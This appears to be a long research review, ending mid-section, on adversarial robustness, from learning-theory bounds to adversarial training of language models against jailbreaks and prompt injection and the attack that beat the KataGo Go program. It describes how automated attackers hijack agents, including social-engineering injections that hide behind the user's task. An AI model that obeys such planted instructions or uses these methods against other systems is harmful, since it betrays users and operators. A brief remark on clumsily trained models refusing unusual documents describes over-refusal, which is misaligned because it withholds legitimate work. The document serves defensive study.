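In August and September 2026, two papers proved that robustness requires no extra data in the worst case. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) was published first. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) reached the result independently and extended it to problems where no available classifier is perfectly robust.

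Their theorem concerns a family of classifiers, for example all weighted sums of 3,072 values. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For these weighted sums it is 3,072. If some member of the family makes no mistakes under attack, a learner can reach an error rate *e* with about

n ≈ VC dimension / e

examples, apart from constants. An error rate of 1% takes roughly 300,000 examples. The surprise is that the formula is the same with or without an attacker, whatever changes the attacker may make.

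This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues. The formula covers the hardest possible data, for which even ordinary learning takes many examples. The two-class model is so easy that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, so robustness can require more examples and still need far fewer than 300,000. Real photographs are probably somewhere in between, so we can't tell from either result how many of them a robust network needs.

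The new theorem also requires a different kind of training. An idealised form of adversarial training chooses the classifier in a family that makes the fewest mistakes on attacked training examples. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that this can fail even if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, and that for some families every method that must return a single member fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri get around this by using many classifiers. They robustly train each one on a random subset containing about half the examples, then combine the classifiers' predictions by vote.

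Voting works because each classifier resists attacks on every example in its own subset. If the vote failed on many examples left out of training, the classifiers' mistakes would show which examples each of them had not been trained on. A family of classifiers with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns of mistakes for this to happen.

The exact method takes a lot of computation because it trains on every possible subset. A sampled version takes much less, but the number of training runs depends on the family's dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than its VC dimension. Montasser proved that for some families, no method that treats robust training as a black box can use substantially fewer runs. It is also unclear how much the failure of single classifiers matters for deep learning, since a vote among networks is itself a larger network. Hanneke and Shaeiri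 suggest testing whether voting would reduce overfitting in adversarial training.

Accepting a weaker standard of robustness can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes cases in which resisting nearly all permitted changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting all of them takes far more. Meeting the weaker standard would help against random damage, but an attacker will look for the changes that still fool the model.

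### Must robustness cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which unlimited data can't make a classifier both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has *d* weak features, each with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

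Suppose *d* is 3,072 and η is 3/√*d*, or about 0.054. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all of them reduces the noise to 1/√*d*, a third of the signal. The sign of that average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 2η, about 0.11, can shift every weak feature's mean from +η to −η. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other class, while the reliable feature stays close to +1 or −1.

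The trade-off follows from what a classifier does when the two kinds of clue disagree. In normal data, the reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four-fifths of those cases right by going with the weak features. The attacker now creates the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs, where the reliable feature is right. The classifier goes with the weak features there too, at least four-fifths of the time, and is left with at most 0.2 × 95%, or 19%, robust accuracy. In general,

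robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean error rate

so 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and 95% allows 95%.

The argument applies to any classifier, however it was made, but only if no better robust clue exists. If the robust clue were always right, a classifier could use it alone without losing accuracy. Photographs might well contain enough robust clues, since people recognise them without the faint patterns. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle clues that people ignore.

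Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for a forced trade-off in real image collections. They measured how close images from different classes come to each other, taking the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Collection | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual budget |
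|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

In every collection, the classes are more than twice the budget apart, though the figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives an image the label of the class with the nearest member. In CIFAR-10, any two classes are at least 0.212 apart, so an image that moves by less than 0.106 is still nearest to its own class. That limit is over three times the usual budget.

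The measurement shows that these images don't force a trade-off, but the test is easy to pass, because two pictures count as 0.212 apart if one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness levels out of 255. Constructing the perfect classifier also requires every image in each class, whereas a learner has only a sample. Yang and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee perfect performance on the full distribution. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, people took some attacked images of horses for dogs, which suggests that human categories come closer together than the images in the collection do.

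On existence, I would expect Yang and colleagues to be largely right.

A harder question is whether a learner can find such a classifier from a limited sample. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods left large gaps between performance on training and test images. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of a network during training, narrowed those gaps. This suggests that the training methods are one cause of today's trade-off.

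### How large must a robust network be?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting training data smoothly takes far more weights than merely fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow.
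- The weights are not astronomically large.
- The data satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any slowly changing function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example.

Under isoperimetry, one particular smooth function is very unlikely to fit *n* noisy labels. The chance is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* weights can represent something like exp(*p*) different functions, ignoring logarithms, so one of them will probably fit only if *p* is at least *nd*/*L*². Rearranging gives

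L ≳ √( n · d / p )

To keep *L* from growing with the data, a network therefore needs about *n* × *d* weights. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 weights might still fit the labels, but the lower bound on its steepness would be 55 times higher.

The 154 million figure assumes that all 3,072 values are independent dimensions, but photographs vary in far fewer ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller *effective dimension*. Salvatore and colleagues' neighbour-based estimate for CIFAR-10 photographs is 24, which would lower the requirement to 1.2 million weights. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predict that one to ten million weights are needed. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached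 95% at three million.

For ImageNet, they suggest that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robust networks of the time had at most a billion. But one estimate they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million. They call the whole comparison highly speculative.

The law also doesn't apply to networks that don't fit the noise. Applied naively to Bartoldson and colleagues' 300 million synthetic images, the law would require over 900 billion weights, but their record network has 366 million. That network saw most images only once or twice, so it had little chance to memorise noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early has the same effect.

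Later theorems show how much the law depends on its assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves nearly the same bound for common two-layer networks without limiting the size of the weights. The law is false for three-layer networks with unlimited weights. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with more extreme values, but the full bound then applies only while the network is fairly small compared with the dataset. For larger networks, the proof requires only about *n* × √*d* weights, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and its bound for general data lacks the factor of *d*.

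Meeting the requirement doesn't make a network robust either. Peter cites earlier work on a simple kind of network that stays vulnerable at every size.

### Does high-dimensional geometry make failures inevitable?

On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any region that covers a reasonable share of the surface. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses this to link how often a classifier makes mistakes to how far a typical point is from the nearest one. The classifier had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while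 the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

They proved that the average distance to the nearest mistake can't be much more than

z / √d

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a share of a bell curve equal to the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives *z* = 2.33 and a distance of about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. To double the distance, the classifier has to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000. The geometry doesn't prevent a perfect solution, though. A simpler network suited to the problem reached one with unlimited data. With a million training points it still had mistakes an attacker could find, even though its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

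Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for any classifier and many kinds of data. On a sphere of radius 1, for a class to which the classifier gives no more than half the surface, the share of points that it misclassifies or an attacker can push across the boundary is at least

1 − 0.63 · V · exp( −(d − 1) · ε² / 2 )

*V* is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread over the sphere. With 3,072 dimensions, a budget of 0.1 and *V* = 2, all but about one point in four million are vulnerable. If the class is ten million times denser than an even spread in some places, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Photographs are extremely concentrated compared with random images, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

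Images with values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube, not on a sphere, and in a cube the result is weak when the attacker has a limit per pixel. With a limit of 8/255, the simplest version of the bound is negative even for evenly spread data, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues found examples suggesting that this weakness is real and not a flaw in their proof.

They also tested whether higher dimension itself causes the vulnerability, by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger images, but the fundamental limit didn't get worse. With or without adversarial training, CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, were much easier to attack than enlarged MNIST images, which have 3,136. The variety of the images seems to matter more than the number of pixels.

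Human vision is a good reason to doubt that geometry makes every classifier vulnerable. These theorems cover any rule that assigns labels to images, including human judgment, yet changes that fool networks rarely fool people. Either photographs don't meet the theorems' conditions or people have similar weaknesses that nobody knows how to find. Gilmer and colleagues' own check favours the first explanation. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and was, on average, 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so it could become far more robust without becoming more accurate.

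Later writers are similarly cautious. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the impossibility proofs no longer apply once data are concentrated enough, but concentration alone doesn't guarantee robustness, so theory can't settle whether attacks are inevitable in that case.

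### Could a robust classifier exist but be too hard to find?

There may be no practical way to learn Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier, even if it exists. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists, but a broad class of learning methods needs exponentially many steps to find one. These methods, which include the gradient descent normally used to train neural networks, learn from averages over the data instead of the details of individual examples. The result does not cover methods that compare a new input directly with stored examples.

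*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened both halves of the result. It describes a task for which some classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs, but learning a robust classifier is infeasible if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. Roughly, this is because an efficient learner could distinguish numbers meant to look random from truly random ones.

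Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising animals resembles them. People recognise objects fairly robustly, which suggests that some efficient process can learn to do so, though part of this ability may have evolved rather than been learned. The results do show that even when a robust classifier exists, more computing power may not find it.

### Which limits are specific to training?

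The clearest result against training concerns ordinary training without attacks. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their problem with one reliable feature, a standard linear classifier trained on unlimited normal data gets over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Training the same classifier against attacks gives 95% on both.

No comparable result rules out adversarial training. The proof that it can fail applies to a learner that must return a single member of a fixed family, and voting removes the problem but requires more computation. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem supports using more data, and Bubeck and Sellke's supports using larger networks or not memorising noise. Rival methods don't automatically avoid either requirement. Editing a few weights leaves a network the same size, and Bubeck and Sellke show that distilling a large network into a small one offers almost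 no way around their law. A purifier might help, since it adds weights and what it learned from its own training images.

The accuracy trade-off and the geometric limits apply to any approach that meets their assumptions. A purifier followed by a classifier still turns each image into a label, so the theorems cover it too. A system that may decline to answer can escape the geometric limits, but Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker could then make it refuse normal images. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence wrapped around a language model can't eliminate every failure if it changes prompts continuously and preserves the model's usefulness.

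The cryptographic result is even broader, because it rules out every efficient method of learning a robust classifier for its task, including methods that start by editing a trained network. If someone proved that classifying photographs is a task of that kind, switching from training to another approach would not help.

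## Does training against attacks work for language models and game-playing agents?

Adversarial training has a better record on language models than it had two years ago. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested models trained on collections of old attacks and broke them. In 2026, two groups trained models against much stronger attacks and sharply reduced the success rate of prompt injections. Programs that play the board game Go have done worse, with new opponents beating every defence in the main study of them, even though Go had looked like an easier case.

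### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Finding a good attack is slow because an attacker has to swap whole tokens instead of slightly changing pixel values. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) say in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-based methods take about a minute of processor time per attack. Their training set had 19,157 examples, so attacking each one once would take one processor about 13 days.

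Researchers therefore often have a second language model write the attacks. In a search, that model proposes several versions of an attack, the target responds, a third model scores the responses, and the best version goes into the next round. Researchers can instead train the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it whenever an attack works.

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 budget. Studies of prompt injection usually limit where the attacker may write, such as one email or web page, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

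The aim of training also changes, because the failure is a behaviour rather than a wrong label. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request. Refusing doesn't solve a prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an email that the user wants summarised, because the user still needs the summary. The model has to ignore the hidden instruction and summarise the rest of the email. Clumsy training can produce a model that refuses whenever a document looks unusual.

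### Does size help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of missing labels by turning most of their language models into classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to each text.

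Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds, each with 1,000 attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computing, because each example costs more to process. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on this in a reanalysis of their data, with the method registered in advance. The computing needed to bring attack success under 10% grew as

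N^0.60

where *N* is the number of weights. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much. Since each example costs roughly ten times as much to process, that pays for only about 40% as many examples. The original training of a Pythia model costs about ten times as much at ten times the size, so defence takes a shrinking share of the total.

The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, which means 2.6 to 6 times as much computing for a model ten times as large. The estimate covers only Pythia classifiers, whose training recipe varied with model size, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

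Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power, whether or not a model had undergone adversarial training. On the spam task, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate with somewhat less than twice the computing power per text, so the attacker gains if both sides double.

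The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Measured as a share of the compute used to train the model originally, larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount used in defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from models with at most 6.7 billion weights. They also compare the compute needed to attack a single text with the compute needed for training, which the defender does only once. An attacker who needs a thousand successes, and can't reuse the first one, has to run a new attack for each.

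### Raising the price of an attack

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured jailbreaks by how much computing they use. They argue that a model that fails on the first attempt should not get the same score as one that withstands nine, even if both fail within ten. The table compares three sizes of Qwen2.5 under a compute-heavy attack that uses gradients and a lighter one that picks from a handful of ready-made disguises. It gives the average computing per harmful request at which half the requests have succeeded, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

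| Weights | Gradient attack, cost | Gradient attack, success in ten steps | Ready-made attack, cost | Ready-made attack, success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

Breaking the largest model with the gradient attack took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest. With the ready-made attack, which still nearly always worked, it took less than three times as much. Much of the twentyfold rise comes from the compute needed to run a bigger model, since the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest and each step of the gradient attack runs the target many times.

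People who want guarantees see little progress here. They consider a model that complies with 94% of harmful requests within ten tries a failure, no matter how much effort those tries take. Classical computer security rates a system by its *work factor*, the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should likewise aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than seek perfect robustness.

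Their own results show how hard that is to achieve by making models larger. An attacker will choose the working method that needs the least compute, so the compute needed for the ready-made attack matters most. Even the more demanding attack is practical, since testing 200 requests took at most about ten hours on one processor, or three minutes each. Attackers can also prepare an attack on a small open model and use it against a larger one. Attacks prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to the newer Qwen3-8B, although further effort on the small model hardly raised that figure.

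Later training can also undo earlier gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. After the first stage, in which the model imitates good answers, the ready-made attack succeeded 50% of the time. After two more stages, which taught it to give preferred answers and solve problems with checkable solutions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

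### Training against stronger attacks

*SecPO* is the strongest public evidence that training can protect a language model against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues made two changes to Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trained on simple simulated attacks and still failed against adaptive ones about 90% of the time or more.

For each training example, an attacking model made 240 attempts against the current version of the model being trained, and the strongest attempt became the training input. With many of these searches running at once, training Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, took 18 hours on 16 processors.

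The second was the loss. Meta-SecAlign shows the model a good answer, which does the user's task, and a bad one, which obeys the injection. It then adjusts the model according to a margin:

m = β · ( log[ π(good | attacked) / π(bad | attacked) ] − log[ π₀(good | r) / π₀(bad | r) ] )

π is the model under training, π₀ is a copy from before training that keeps the new model from drifting too far, and β is 0.1. The training pressure is 1/(1 + eᵐ), so it falls as the margin grows. The reference input *r* is the attacked text in Meta-SecAlign and the same text without the injection in SecPO.

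Suppose the old copy is 1,000 times more likely to give the bad answer than the good one when attacked, and a million times more likely to give the good one on clean text. Partway through training, the new model is equally likely to give either answer under attack. Compared with the old copy's behaviour under attack, that is an improvement, so *m* is 0.69 and the pressure has dropped to 0.33. Compared with the old copy's behaviour on clean text, the new model still falls far short, so *m* is −1.38 and the pressure is 0.80. The new loss therefore keeps the pressure high on the examples where the injection had changed the model's behaviour most.

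Chen and colleagues tested both changes with kinds of attack that they had not used in training. The table shows how often an adaptive search succeeded within 800 attempts on simple instruction-following tasks:

| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attacks, old loss (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Stronger attacks, old loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
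| Stronger attacks, new loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

The larger model trained only on attacks that the researchers had collected while training the smaller one. A fixed collection can therefore work, which somewhat contradicts the lesson of the earlier failures, but a search had optimised these attacks against the smaller model as it learned to resist them. Without the new loss, the attacks helped the larger model much less.

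The protection also carried over to AI agents. On 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated office where agents use email, banking and other tools, the best-known adaptive attack hijacked the undefended Qwen model in 81.3% of tasks, the Meta-SecAlign version in 78.8%, and the new version in 8.8%. For all three, the system also repeated the user's request after showing the agent outside text, a small safeguard separate from training. The new version did as well as the undefended model on ordinary work. Although it was trained only on text, it followed none of the instructions planted in images, while the Meta-SecAlign version followed 77% to 100% of them, depending on the attacker's goal.

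Supporters of either standard can cite these results. Attacks still succeeded on seven of the 80 tasks, so the model offers no guarantee, but the average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That cost depends on which models the attacker rents. With cheaper models, Chen and colleagues' released version of the same attack can make all 800 attempts on a task for about $2.50.

Most of the attacks that still worked resembled social engineering, presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In a larger test, the agent also finished the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Chen and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved. Their method assumes the system can mark which text the model should trust, and they didn't apply the new loss to models that reason before answering.

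OpenAI has tried a similar approach on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model with about as much computing as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. In each round, the attacker may edit one item that a defending model will read, such as a web page or a file, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Both models learn from rewards. The attacker earns one if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its task. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker that did not learn.

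OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, released in 2026. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios it had not trained on, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted little more than half of the attacks in some sets that the researchers had held back because they were unusually strong or different. The 4% figure covers only attacks by GPT-Red, which supplied the training data, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red overlooks. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

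### Many attacks or many kinds of attack?

Rewarding an attacking model for every success does little to make it vary its methods. Once it finds a trick that works, it can reword that trick thousands of times. Wallace and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a single defender. With several defenders, each with a different weakness, the attacker learned to look for the weakness of each.

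In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such repetition affects the defender. They let two existing automated attackers practise on the same 560 tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One hijacked the model on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. The other did so on 33% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and tested both copies against three new kinds of attack on 40 unfamiliar tasks. The most effective kind hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller one in 27.5%.

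Those percentages correspond to 19 and 11 of the 40 tasks. Three more comparisons, using a second model and a second way of training, found smaller differences. The larger collection gave worse protection in two of them, by one task and by two, and better protection in the third, by one task. Fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the percentages describe a stress test, not everyday risk. It's reasonable to conclude that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a safer model, but the sample is too small to show that a larger collection usually does harm.

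The researchers attribute this to repetition. They had a language model describe how each attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and reduced the descriptions to 32 basic strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies accounted for attacks from an unrelated source. For the attacker with the smaller collection, the score levelled off at about 0.2. For the one with the larger collection, it stopped rising or fell after the early rounds, even though successful attacks continued to accumulate.

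Their remedy gives the attacker an extra reward for novelty:

novelty reward = success × (1 − score)

Success is 1 or 0, and the score measures how fully the strategies already on the list explain the new attack. Reworded old attacks and novel attacks that fail both get almost no extra reward. The list is rebuilt every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops counting as new.

Training on the resulting attacks lowered the worst hijacking rate on Qwen3-4B to 20.0%, with no other change to the method. The variety of these attacks may not fully explain the drop, because this attacker also collected the most attacks, 8,299. As He and colleagues acknowledge, they haven't shown that poor coverage of strategies was the only cause of the original gap, and nobody has checked the judging model's scores against human opinion.

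The complete method also changes how the defender learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole task, so a model that ignored the injection but then stopped working on the task gets zero, just like one that obeyed the injection. In one of the earlier comparisons, which trained by imitation instead, the share of normal tasks a Llama model completed fell from 40% to 15%. The new method scores each token by whether it is more likely when the model is told to ignore the injected text or to obey it. The model also learns to check each planned action against the user's request.

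With all of this in place, adaptive searches of about 250 attempts hijacked three models in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. For the hardest case, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10.0%. Ability on normal tasks hardly changed. The attacking model had only 4 billion weights, so a stronger one could well succeed more often.

Training against attacks can miss whole kinds of attack. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was trained to resist harmful requests, but only on attacks in natural language. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that an attack which rewrites requests in ordinary language succeeded against it 75% of the time, down from 98% for the standard version of the model. The gradient attack, which produces strings that no person would write, succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%.

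### Why superhuman Go programs still lose

Researchers showed in 2023 that a specially trained opponent could beat KataGo, the strongest open Go program, in 97% of games, even though Go seems a much better setting for achieving robustness. The best Go programs play far above human level, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a player gives up nothing by becoming harder to beat. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs beat it, but it wins against KataGo by leading the program to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. People easily learn to avoid this "cyclic" attack once somebody explains it.

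Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in place: KataGo's developer had added practice games that began from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in case KataGo's older design was at fault. The table gives the attacker's win rates. In the last column, the Go program examines 65,536 positions before each move. KataGo needs only 64 for superhuman play, while the transformer program needs about 32,768 to match the best human players.

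| Defence | Original attack | Attack retrained against the defence | Retrained attack, program searching 65,536 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – | – |
| Practice from chosen positions | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 90% | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | – | 78% |

The 56% comes from a different attacker, which played a newer version of KataGo that had more of this practice. Retraining an attacker took much less computing than training the program it beat. The 92% attacker used 8% as much as the defence, and the 90% attacker used 26%.

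Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. A person would hardly notice the change and could defend in the same way, but KataGo had to learn each version separately. One attack was of a new kind. It tricked the program into giving away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of games at a moderate level of search.

The result is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it appears. KataGo trained against only nine attackers, whereas image classifiers face new attacks at every training step. There were so few attackers because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. After practising against an attack, KataGo beat it more than 95% of the time. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still solve the problem, if somebody finds a way to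 produce them with less computing.

They also suspect that the way Go programs learn contributes to their vulnerability. A program that plays only against copies of itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. OpenAI later found that a varied population of defenders made GPT-Red a better attacker, but this doesn't show that the same change would make a Go program safe.

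### Can a model protect itself by thinking longer?

More search made the Go attacks less effective. One attacker won 81% of its games when the defended KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Language models can do something similar by reasoning longer before they answer. This is a third way to improve robustness, besides training and outside safeguards. It doesn't change the weights or add a component, but it uses more compute for every answer.

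Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, more resistant to attack. A variety of attacks succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks and hadn't told the models what kind of attack to expect. Longer reasoning didn't help in some important cases.

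*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that thinking longer makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the attacker can't see their reasoning. If the reasoning is visible, thinking longer makes them less robust. Hiding it doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning or reach the model through tools it uses while it thinks.

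*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for example after adversarial training. It proposes that a model can use reasoning to follow a safety instruction only if the attacked input is similar enough to its training data. Weakening the attacks, which made the inputs more similar to that data, let less robust models benefit too. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning adds to what adversarial training achieves but can't replace it.

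The Go results suggest the same caution. The attacker produced by the nine rounds still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Searching further ahead doesn't help much if the program evaluates the positions it reaches incorrectly.

### Will better learners become robust anyway?

Some people expect ordinary progress to solve the problem, because AI systems keep getting better at learning from few examples. Some research supports this. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more data than accuracy does, and learning more from each example has the same effect as having more data. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer attacked examples in training and often generalise better to attacks of a different kind. Tseng and colleagues say their Go defences lacked two things, efficient generalisation and variety in training. If KataGo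 could learn the danger of rings as quickly as an amateur does, it would not need to train on every version of the ring attack.

The reply is that a model can become much better at its task without learning to resist attacks, and that better learning helps only if training shows the model what it has to resist. KataGo passed human level long ago, and adversarial training gave it many games that depended on recognising a ring of stones, but it learned only the particular rings it had seen. Similarly, the extra images Carmon and colleagues used did not make models robust without adversarial training.

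Models that learn better are also better at attacking. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, and in a test based on a public prompt-injection contest, its attacks succeeded in more scenarios than those of the human contestants. Chen and colleagues hope that only defenders will have the best attackers, because recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write prompt injections. But they found that several capable open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, do help.

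## Can a trained model be edited to remove the weakness?

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of attacks, and nobody can list in advance every attack a model will face. Model editing would avoid both problems if the weakness were in an identifiable part of the network, such as a few neurons or one direction in its internal activity. Researchers could also inspect what they had changed, instead of inferring its effect from more attacks. Edits have repaired some specific weaknesses, such as CLIP misclassifying a picture because of a word written in it. There is much less evidence that an edit can make an ordinary classifier resist small pixel changes in general.

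### How overlapping features could help an attacker

The most developed theory about what to edit concerns superposition. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a layer's activity as a list of numbers, and a *feature*, such as fur or written text, as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, it represents more features than that, say 100, by letting their directions overlap a little. This works well as long as few features are present at once, but it causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

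*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that attackers could exploit this. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 80 others by 0.1 each, so that raising any one of them by 1 raises the target by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of the 80 by 0.05 gets only 0.005 from each, but the total is

80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4

Pushing on the target feature directly, with the same limit of 0.05, would move it by 0.05. Using both methods, the attacker moves it by 0.45, nine times as far. On normal inputs, few features are active and their effects partly cancel. If the 80 pushes had random signs, they would typically add up to about 0.045. A network can learn a threshold that filters out interference of that size, but not a shift of 0.4.

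The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear classifiers, with features in place of pixels. The attacker's gain depends on how the change is limited. If the limit is on the change's overall length, the best attack moves the target only √(1 + 80 × 0.1²), or 1.34, times as far as a direct push.

### Two sets of toy experiments

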